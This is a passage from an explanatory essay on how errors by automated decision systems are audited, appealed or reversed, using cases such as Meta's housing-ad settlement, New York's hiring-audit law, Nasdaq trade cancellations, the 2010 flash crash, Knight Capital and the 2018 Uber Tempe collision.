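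Douek is persuasive about faults of design, and Klonick about what follows from them. Klonick quotes Douek as wanting to expand reform "beyond individual error correction", which doesn't require abolishing appeals. They disagree more about where regulators should put their effort than about whether to keep appeals. Neither gives a reason to think an audit would reveal what a particular user meant by a post, which may determine whether the post broke the rules.

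### Six conditions for substitution

These objections don't rule out substitution everywhere. An audit can take the place of a challenge if:

- the records show the error
- the person has nothing to add
- the harm is small, or the operator can reverse it
- the auditor can identify each person wronged
- the remedy arrives without an application
- the auditor is independent of the operator

An audit can stand in for a challenge only when the error is visible and the person has nothing to add. Otherwise, people such as the 300 claimants would lose out without appeals. An audit that can't identify the people affected, or waits for them to apply, does not give them the remedy a challenge would. The size of the harm matters because audits are slow, and because people have more reason to want a hearing when they stand to lose more. The audit's independence matters because, without challenges, hardly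 anyone outside the operator would notice a bad audit.

Some decisions meet all six conditions. Suppose a bank's software charges a £12 late fee to customers who paid on time, because it miscounts public holidays. The bank's records show the date of every payment, so customers have nothing to add. The bank can refund each account automatically while a regulator checks its work. Making each customer complain would only reduce the number who got their money back.

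The table applies the conditions to four harder cases.

| Condition | Advertisement never shown | Blocked payment | Refused loan | Welfare fraud finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records show the error | Only as a pattern across many people | Not until the customer confirms the payment | A misapplied rule, yes; a false credit entry, no | A bad calculation, yes; the person's intent, no |
| Person has nothing to add | Yes, as they don't know about it | No | No | No |
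| Harm is small or reversible | Usually for one advertisement, less so for many | Usually, but not if they miss a flight | Often not, if they lose a house | No |
| Auditor can identify each person | No | Yes, if the bank logs confirmations | Yes for a misapplied rule, rarely for a biased model | Yes, the agency has a list |
| Remedy needs no application | Only for future advertisements | Yes, the bank can credit the account | Partly, as the lender can only make a new offer | Yes for refunds, no for other losses |
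| Auditor is independent | Depends who appoints and pays them | Yes, if a regulator does it | Yes, if a regulator does it | Not if the agency reviews itself |

An audit can't stand in for an individual challenge in any of the four cases. The blocked payment comes closest if the bank asks the customer straight away, but the customer's answer is itself a quick form of challenge. For the loan and the fraud finding, an audit can correct some faults faster than appeals would, but it can't deal with facts only the person knows.

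The advertisement case fails for a different reason. Nobody can tell who would have seen the advertisement under a fair system, so an audit can't compensate the people who missed it. But those people couldn't have brought a challenge either, so relying on an audit, the only safeguard available, takes nothing away from them.

### Housing advertisements on Meta's platforms

On 21 June 2022 the US government sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, alleging that its software chose who saw housing advertisements partly by characteristics such as race and sex, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, gave up one of its targeting tools, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.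 In January 2023 the two sides agreed the system's targets, and the Justice Department announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works. It starts with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms. It works out each group's share of all the advertisements this audience saw, then compares that with the group's share of showings for the housing advertisement:

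variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|.

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40 per cent of the showings and women 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10 per cent. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to bring each group's share of showings closer to its share of the eligible audience. Meta had to keep the variance within 10 per cent by sex for 91.7 per cent of advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, and by race for 81 per cent of them. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

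The consultancy Guidehouse checked compliance by recalculating the variance for each advertisement. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid it. Every four months, Meta also supplied the figures, as totals for each group. Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no advertisements of its own, so it could confirm Meta's arithmetic more easily than the underlying figures.

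Meta could also meet the targets without helping anyone. If the eligible audience were half men and half women, an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. Meta could also meet the 81 per cent target while ignoring its largest advertisements. Imana and colleagues had no spending data for housing, so they used 2024 political advertisements to estimate the possible effect. The largest 19 per cent of those advertisements accounted for 78.9 per cent of all showings. They found no evidence that Meta had left out its biggest advertisers.

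They then ran 36 pairs of advertisements for things like hair products and insurance, turning the system on for only one of each pair by labelling it as housing. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. Part of this improvement may come from their method. They couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average result with the system on, which makes those advertisements look close to the target.

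Their finding about reach doesn't depend on that estimate. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02 per cent more. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons. Dividing the budget equally among four groups defined by race and sex reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. The official reviewer could not have discovered the higher cost, because Meta did not have to report what advertisers paid.

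Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where the court had set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as one for a job or credit, Black users received 55 to 60 per cent of the showings, close to the 60 to 65 per cent without the system. The figure was 43 to 44 per cent under the housing label. The test used only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the court's targets made a difference.

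The settlement therefore changed how Meta distributes housing advertisements, which individual complaints would have been very unlikely to do. But the terms the Justice Department lists include nothing for people who missed a home because of the old system, and the official audit measured something slightly different from what those people needed it to measure.

A more recent settlement gives the company less control over its auditor. In August 2026 a court approved an agreement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026), Meta and a committee of the states will choose the auditor together. The agreement gives individuals no new right to sue but does not affect their existing claims.

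### New York City's hiring audits

New York City relies on audits to control hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, who must test whether the software disadvantages people by sex, race or ethnicity. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require such an audit. Employers must commission one every year and publish a summary. They must also tell candidates about the software and their option to request another selection process.

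The auditor compares how often the software selects people from each group. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using software that scores badly. The law also gives rejected candidates no right to a review, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

It also covers only some software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer needs an audit if it relies entirely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human. An employer can avoid the law by saying its managers give more weight to interviews than to the software, and a candidate has no easy way to check whether that is true.

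In June 2025, the head of the city department that enforces the law told the city council that her department had not received many complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, suggested another reason for the lack of complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's information line with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If real complaints were misdirected as often, the department received only about one in four of those made by phone. Many candidates would not have called, because they can't tell whether an employer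 should have commissioned an audit.

In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some involving doubts about whether auditors were independent. The department had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

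Those 32 companies were on lists of employers that had published an audit. An employer that ignored the law completely would not have been among them, so 17 violations in 32 companies are weak evidence of how many employers comply.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review audits more carefully, but refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it was unlikely to see such evidence with so few complaints and no search of its own.

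New York's law was supposed to spare job candidates from having to prove discrimination, yet the city depended on them to report employers that had skipped the audit. DLA Piper puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but the city can impose it only if it learns about the violation.

### Using appeals and audits together

Appeals can show an auditor where to look, as the lawyers' cases did for the Dutch student grants. In the benefits example, about 700 of the 1,000 successful appeals concern the misread form. If 5 per cent of all claims included that form, it is 14 times as common among successful appeals as among claims overall. The agency could have found the fault this way without drawing a random sample.

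The agency still needs the random sample to learn about people who don't appeal. If three of the 30 wrongly decided claimants in the sample had appealed, the agency can estimate that about 10 per cent of those wronged appeal. With such small numbers, the true share could be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. A larger sample could show whether some groups hardly ever appeal, for example because the agency's letters are only in English. New York's department declined to look for the share of wronged people who appeal when it decided not to study its low number of complaints.

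Appeals also check the auditor. If people keep winning appeals against decisions the auditor marked correct, either the auditor's standard is too lenient or the appellants are providing facts the auditor didn't have.

An audit can also give individuals evidence they could not collect themselves. An audit of thousands of loans might show that a lender's model undervalues self-employment. A job candidate rejected in New York could use a published impact ratio of 0.5 to support a discrimination claim, though the ratio alone would not prove that the software had treated them unfairly.

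The law could give audit results more weight. For instance, if an audit found that more than a fifth of decisions in a class were wrong, the operator might have to prove its case in every appeal from that class. Under such a rule, an early audit of the fraud findings Michigan made by computer alone would have required the agency to prove intent whenever someone appealed. Claimants would still have had to appeal, so the agency would also have needed to send them the audit results and a simple way to reply.

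## Fast decisions that can be undone

An exchange can't hold up a share trade while somebody checks it, and a bank can't have an employee read every card payment. People may still be able to challenge and reverse these decisions afterwards. An exchange can cancel a trade half an hour later, and a cardholder can dispute a charge weeks after the bank's software approved it. How much a reversal helps depends on what happened between the decision and the reversal.

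### What speed changes

Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, distinguishes four dimensions of a decision system's speed.

**Duration** is the time it takes to reach a judgment. Software can judge a conversation before it has finished. In Susser's example, someone posts a threat to kill another user, and later posts show that the other user is a friend who had just lured them to a surprise party. A better model would not have helped, because the later posts did not exist yet. A later review can therefore be more accurate than the first decision even if the reviewer is no more capable than the software.

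**Timing** is when the system intervenes. Fast software can stop a payment or a post before it goes through, whereas a slower institution could act only afterwards. Susser draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who warned that enforcing a badly written rule perfectly also multiplies its errors. Sometimes even the supposed victim would rather ignore a breach, as when a copyright owner welcomes the free publicity.

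**Frequency** is how often the system judges someone. Credit scores used to change about once a month, but credit bureaus now adjust them constantly. That leaves people less time to notice a lapse and make up for it, and a score may have changed again before they can contest it.

**Lived time** is how these decisions feel to the people judged. Susser suggests that people will feel unable to understand or challenge decisions that come too fast and too often, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

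Speed can also move work to a later stage. Suppose careful human review of a million posts would take two minutes each, or about 33,000 hours. Software judges them almost instantly, but 100,000 users appeal, and staff spend ten minutes on each appeal, or about 17,000 hours. The platform has halved its staff time. But if each user also spends 15 minutes writing the appeal, that adds 25,000 hours, and the whole process takes more human time than careful review would have. Susser thinks something like this happened in content moderation, where platforms first accepted errors so they could operate at scale, then had to build slow appeals systems when users objected. Auditing unfair software also adds work later.

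### Cancelling a share trade

Trading firms' software can buy or sell at an absurd price because of a fault or a mistyped number. Nasdaq, a large American exchange, explains how it handles such trades in *Clearly Erroneous Filing*. A firm has 30 minutes from the trade to complain online, giving the time, share, quantity and price, which side it was on, and why it believes the trade was a mistake. An official generally rules within 30 minutes of the complaint, and at the latest before the market opens the next trading day. If the trade was clearly erroneous, the official declares it void. Officials can also review a trade without a complaint.

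The official compares the price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before the disputed trade. The difference has to reach a threshold:

| Reference price | Regular hours | Before and after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

Suppose a share last sold for $40 and a firm's software pays $48 for it in the evening. That is 20 per cent above the last price, which is over the threshold for cancellation, so the firm can get the trade cancelled. If the software pays $43, the difference is 7.5 per cent, which is below the threshold, and the trade normally stands even if the firm can prove that it was an accident. Officials may weigh other circumstances, such as a system failure or fresh news.

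Unlike in most of the challenges discussed so far, the complaint may well come from the operator of the faulty software. If the trade is cancelled, the firm on the other side loses a bargain though it did nothing wrong. It may also have resold the shares already. If it bought 1,000 shares at a mistaken $20 and sold them at $38, and the purchase was then cancelled, it would owe 1,000 shares that it doesn't have. A short deadline for complaints limits that danger. Nasdaq's rule has had a 30-minute window for most of the trading day since 1998, according to a notice from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers.

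FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* gives its officers a similar power to cancel off-exchange trades on their own initiative. The rule also covers mistakes that last for days, such as when traders misread information about a share issue and badly misprice the shares. FINRA can cancel every trade based on the mistake, except those that have reached their settlement date, when shares and money change hands.

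### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2 p.m. on 6 May 2010, amid worries about Greece's debts, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down about 1.5 per cent, according to testimony to Congress two weeks later by the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Shortly after 2.30 p.m. prices collapsed, then largely recovered within minutes.

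Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that these prices came from "stub quotes", which dealers had posted to meet a duty to quote prices continuously but never expected anyone to accept. In about 20 minutes, firms made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices more than 60 per cent away from their 2.40 p.m. level. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel these trades.

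Many other trades at very low prices stood. If a share was worth $40 at 2.40 p.m., an investor who sold it for $15 got it back because the price had fallen by 62.5 per cent, but one who sold it for $17, a fall of 57.5 per cent, lost $23. Sorting out the trades also took time. CME Group, whose futures exchanges had cancelled nothing, pointed out that many share trades were still unsettled on 10 May.

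That September the SEC approved a trial of uniform rules for such reviews, and in 2022 it considered Nasdaq's proposal to make them permanent (SEC, 2022). When a mistake affects 20 or more securities within five minutes, the threshold is now 30 per cent, which both of the investors above would have met. FINRA and the exchanges choose the reference prices together. Firms cannot appeal against a joint ruling because, according to the rule, so many trades may be affected that the market needs an immediate, final answer.

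Since the crash, the exchanges have also introduced price bands, which prevent many bad trades. The bands move with the market, and nobody is supposed to trade outside them. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds in regular hours, the exchange that lists it has to pause trading in it, which prevents further trades even though no one can pause an individual trade.

Price bands have partly replaced cancelling trades. During regular hours, exchanges now review trades in shares with bands only in exceptional cases, such as when the bands were unavailable or an exchange's own fault let a trade through. Nasdaq argued to the SEC that the bands already gave similar protection. According to a filing by the exchange MIAX (2022), trading firms had asked for certainty that trades inside the bands would stand. They got it, but in return they have no remedy for a mistake inside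 a band. Price tests had never helped much with mistakes at ordinary prices, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012.

Exchanges are now extending both safeguards to the night, when fewer people trade and prices can jump. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved overnight price bands, which are expected to start on 6 December 2026. The bands are based on two prices, the official close and the last sale at 7.45 p.m., and run from 20 per cent below the lower price to 20 per cent above the higher. A share that closed at $40 and sold for $42 that evening could trade between $32 and $50.40. Trading will not pause automatically, but an exchange can halt trading in a share for the rest of the night. Nasdaq also proposed to apply its cancellation rule in its new night session, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations;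 The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026).

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

An official needs only two prices and the time to cancel a trade. To find out why thousands of trades went wrong, investigators also need the orders, including those that firms withdrew before anyone accepted them. After the crash of 6 May 2010, which lasted minutes, they had to assemble these orders from separate systems. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page from the US futures regulator, the CFTC, dates its joint preliminary findings with the SEC to 18 May and the full findings to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

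The SEC proposed a single audit log for the whole market 20 days after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the log was complete. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how this log, the Consolidated Audit Trail, works. Exchanges and brokers report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order. The system links these events under one order number, so investigators can follow an order from the first broker to the final trade, or find traders who try to move the price by placing orders they intend to cancel.

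The log no longer contains customers' names, addresses or birth years. It gives each customer a code, which lets regulators follow that customer's trades across brokers. They have to ask the brokers separately who the customer is. An older request system supplies names, but only for completed trades, so an investigator may have to combine records from both systems.

The log was designed for about 14.6 trillion records a year but took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the one for 2026 was about $156 million.

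Part of the saving comes from keeping less data. In March, the SEC (2026) allowed the exchanges to delete all data older than three years. If an investigator uncovers a scheme in its fourth year, the log may no longer hold the scheme's earliest orders.

People also dispute whether the log should exist in this form and who should pay for it. Investors and others have sued over the SEC's authority to require it, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the order that set out how it would be funded. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes a statement by SEC commissioner Hester Peirce defending people's right to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, argued in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should fund the log from its own budget, which would suit SIFMA's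 members.

On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to do so and to take control of the log from the 29 exchanges and other bodies that own it. Brokers would report much the same information as they do now. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* points out that the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which would probably pass them on, so brokers and their customers would still pay. The SEC has not decided who would run the system or on what terms the owners would hand it over.

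Regulators can use the log to explain a crash or prove manipulation, but it doesn't help the investor who sold at $17, because the period for cancelling trades ends long before anyone has reconstructed what happened in the market.

### Disputing a card charge

Credit card customers in the United States have much longer to object. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 gives them 60 days from the first bill that shows a charge to dispute it in writing, though debit cards come under a different law. Kaminski and Urban use the Act as their example of a detailed rule that includes grounds for winning a dispute. It lists what counts as a billing error, including a charge the customer did not authorise, a wrong amount, and goods that never arrived.

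Suppose a shop charges a customer $300 for headphones and never sends them. The card issuer has 30 days to acknowledge the customer's letter disputing the charge, unless it settles the matter sooner. It then has to investigate and either correct the bill or explain its refusal within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Until then the customer can withhold the $300, and the issuer may not report it as overdue. An issuer that breaks these rules forfeits up to $50 of the disputed sum, even if the charge turns out to be correct.

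The issuer removes the charge and any interest on it, so the customer doesn't have to find the shop or sue it. The issuer can usually recover the money from the shop's bank through a chargeback, a reversal under the card network's rules. The shop can reply with evidence, such as proof of delivery.

None of this helps a customer whose bank has blocked a genuine payment. A blocked payment never appears on a bill, so there is no billing error to dispute. Under the rules for another American law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must normally give reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, but declining a single card payment at the till generally doesn't count as refusing credit. The customer can ask the bank to lift the block, as the man at the airport car-hire desk did, but there is no payment to refund.

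The difference affects how banks set their thresholds. Let F be what a bank loses when it lets a fraudulent payment through, and B what it loses when it blocks a genuine one. If the chance of fraud is p, allowing the payment costs the bank p × F on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when

p > B / (B + F).

Suppose F is $90 and B is $10, the fees and goodwill the bank loses when it wrongly blocks a payment. The bank should then block any payment with more than a 10 per cent chance of fraud. If it also had to pay the customer $50 for each wrongful block, B would be $60 and the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. The law on disputed charges raises F but not B, so it gives banks a reason to block more genuine payments. The effect is weaker for online purchases, where the shop often bears the cost of fraud.

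### Restoring a removed post

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict posts or accounts, and it lets users challenge those decisions in two stages. In the first stage, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and software may not decide them alone. The Act requires "timely" decisions but doesn't set a number of days.

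A user can also take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. However, the platform does not have to follow the decision.

According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in roughly the Act's first two years of full operation, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent. Outside bodies handled far fewer disputes, reviewing about 1,800 over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. As with the insurance appeals, neither percentage is an error rate for all decisions.

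Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform met its duties under the Act, including the duty to handle complaints properly. If the opinion is not wholly positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will make them or why it will do something else.

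Auditors can see how many complaints a platform received, how it decided them and how many decisions it reversed, because platforms must publish this information. But the Act doesn't require auditors to investigate why decisions were reversed. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts under each of two rules and receives 5,000 complaints about each. It restores 4,000 posts under the first rule and 500 under the second. An auditor who checks only how the platform handled complaints could approve both results, because the platform corrected its mistakes. Investigating why the first rule led to eight times as many reversals would also involve sampling the 95,000 removals under that rule that nobody challenged.

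The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and requires the largest platforms to assess how their moderation systems contribute to wider risks, such as those to freedom of expression. An auditor could use the reversals to check both the indicators and the assessments. Unless someone does, Douek's objection holds, and a platform can restore posts for years without repairing the filter that removes them.

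### What makes correction work

| | Share trade on Nasdaq | US credit card charge | Post removed in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A firm's complaint, or an official | The customer's letter | The user's complaint |
| Time to complain | 30 minutes | 60 days from the bill | At least six months |
| Time to decide | Usually 30 minutes | At most 90 days | No fixed limit for the platform; usually 90 days for an outside body |
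| Who decides | An exchange official | The card issuer | The platform, then an outside body if the user asks |
| Test of error | Distance from a reference price | A list of billing errors | The platform's rules and the law |
| What comes back | The shares and the money | The charge and any interest | The post or account |

A deadline for the decision-maker matters more to the wronged person than a long period for complaining. Users in the EU have months to object when a platform removes their content, but a platform that takes three weeks to answer may not have broken any fixed limit. A card issuer, by contrast, has a deadline and loses money if it misses it.

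A clear test makes quick decisions possible. An exchange official can compare $48 with $40 in seconds, whereas someone reviewing a post may have to work out whether it is satire. But a clear test also draws arbitrary lines, as it did for the investor who sold at $17, and misses errors it doesn't measure, such as buying the wrong share at the right price. Traders accept the rule partly because they can predict its results. A vaguer test would protect more people who make mistakes but leave everyone else less sure that their trades would stand.

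Somebody also has to hold what the person lost, and whoever decides has to be able to get it back from them. The exchange can order both sides of a trade to undo it because both belong to the exchange or trade through a member. The card issuer can recover the money from the shop through the card network, and the platform has the post on its own servers. The blocked payment differs most from the disputed charge in this respect, because the bank can unblock the card but can't give the customer a seat on a plane that has left.

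### What a reversal leaves out

Even if a platform restores a post exactly as it was, the post may have little value by then. Suppose a user posts the meeting point for a Saturday protest, the platform's filter removes it on Thursday, and a reviewer puts it back on Monday. The platform will count the complaint as a success, although nobody who needed the post saw it in time.

Most posts lose their audience more gradually. If a post's expected number of new views halves every h hours, and the platform removes it at once and restores it after t hours, the share of its audience that it loses is

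1 − 2^(−t/h),

assuming that it resumes where it would have been anyway. With a half-life of six hours, a post loses 29 per cent of its audience if the platform restores it after three hours and 94 per cent if it takes a day. An outside body that uses its full 90 days can establish that the user was right but can't give them back any readers. If the platform treated a restored post as new, it could recover some of the audience, though not for the protest.

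Removing a message can also harm people who did not write it. Susser argues that the removal may end a conversation that would have led to agreement or an apology. A user who gets the message back a week later can't resume the argument where it stopped. When an exchange cancels a trade, an investor who loses a bargain may already have turned down another one.

For decisions like these, a slower first judgment can be worth more than a good appeal, and platforms have sometimes offered one only to certain users. Susser describes Facebook's XCheck programme, which the Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021. When the company's systems flagged a post by a politician or celebrity, better-trained staff reviewed it before anyone took it down. Ordinary users got the fast decision and had to ask Facebook to restore their posts.

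## Fast decisions that cannot be undone

A later review may achieve little for two reasons. The first is that some harm is permanent. A platform can restore a removed post, even if most of its audience has gone, but nobody can undo a fatal crash caused by a self-driving car. The second is that a system can make so many mistakes before anyone notices that nobody can correct them all, even if each one would be easy to reverse. Noticing a fault sooner reduces the number of mistakes, but it doesn't help people who have already been permanently harmed.

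### Counting the mistakes before a system stops

If a fault makes a steady share of decisions wrong, and the operator stops the system as soon as someone notices, then

wrong decisions = decisions per second × share that are wrong × detection lag in seconds.

Suppose a payment system makes 2,000 decisions a second, a fault makes 0.5 per cent of them wrong, and 45 minutes (2,700 seconds) pass before anyone notices. By then, it has made 2,000 × 0.005 × 2,700 = 27,000 wrong decisions.

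| Change | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 27,000 |
| Limit the system to 200 decisions a second | 2,700 |
| Reduce the share that are wrong to 0.1 per cent | 5,400 |
| Notice after 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| Stop automatically after 10 seconds | 100 |

The detection lag usually offers the most room for improvement. Cutting it from 45 minutes to 10 seconds reduces the damage by a factor of 270, and few businesses could slow their systems enough to achieve the same reduction.

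The three factors can also depend on one another. Suppose the bank investigates only after 50 complaints, and one wronged customer in 100 complains. The system will make about 5,000 wrong decisions before the bank investigates, however fast the system works. A lower error rate delays the investigation but does not reduce that number. The system also makes mistakes while the complaints are on their way. At ten wrong decisions a second, a one-day delay in complaining adds 864,000.

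### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute software failure. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held Power Peg, an old function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

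In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the switch turned on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop.

Between about 8.01 that morning and the market's opening at 9.30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned staff, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

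After the opening, the software turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up, so the detection lag was short. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. For a case like this, the formula should include the time it takes to stop the system as well as the detection lag.

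An automatic stop could have prevented most of the loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares collected, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, eventually reaching about $6.65 billion, so a connected limit would have taken effect in about a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

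Cancelling trades afterwards helped little, because most were made at prices too close to normal to qualify. The trades also moved the market, so other investors paid more or less than they otherwise would have.

A rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to automatically block orders that exceeded preset financial limits. Knight had reviewed its controls under this rule without considering what would happen if its order software malfunctioned. It had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a trading desk used test data by mistake, but had changed only the system involved. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

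### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

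| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The label changes to "other", an unknown object that the software expects to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The label switches between vehicle and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The label changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
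| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software again labels her a bicycle, now in the car's path, and recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | A warning sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The safety driver turns the wheel |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop. Within the software's limits on braking, stopping from 44 mph would have taken about 41 metres, which the car covered in roughly two seconds. But each time the software changed its label for her, it ignored her earlier positions and lost track of where she was heading. Susser warns that software can misjudge an activity by looking at a single moment of it, as Uber's did at every change of label. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

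When the software did recognise the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash altogether. By then it was too late to prevent the crash, so the software did not brake hard, even though this could have softened the impact. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

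A communication delay made it unclear from the logs whether the car had started its gradual slowdown before the safety driver took the wheel.

The NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the crash. Uber had already changed the software by December 2018, when it resumed testing. The new version stored an object's earlier positions, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked at once in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber was testing its own repair on a crash it had already studied, so the result is little evidence of how the software would perform in other situations.

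The NTSB also recommended that federal regulators require safety assessments from companies testing such cars, and that Arizona vet them before issuing permits. The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The investigation could therefore make later tests safer without establishing what Uber owed the woman's family.

Cameras inside Uber's cars recorded the safety drivers, but the company rarely checked the footage. On the night of the crash, the driver spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. If she or other drivers had done this on earlier trips, an audit of a few random recordings each week could have revealed it before anyone died.

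### What automated cars must record and report

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), each car must have a data storage system for safety-related information, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting how their cars perform. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human.

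The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules should take effect in January 2027. Countries adopted them under two separate agreements. The agreement covering the United States and China does not oblige members to accept cars approved elsewhere.

The United States already requires companies to report a crash if automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. This rule, set by the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, applies even if the software handed control to a human just before the impact. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opened, or a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes that meet the order's damage criteria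 go into a monthly report.

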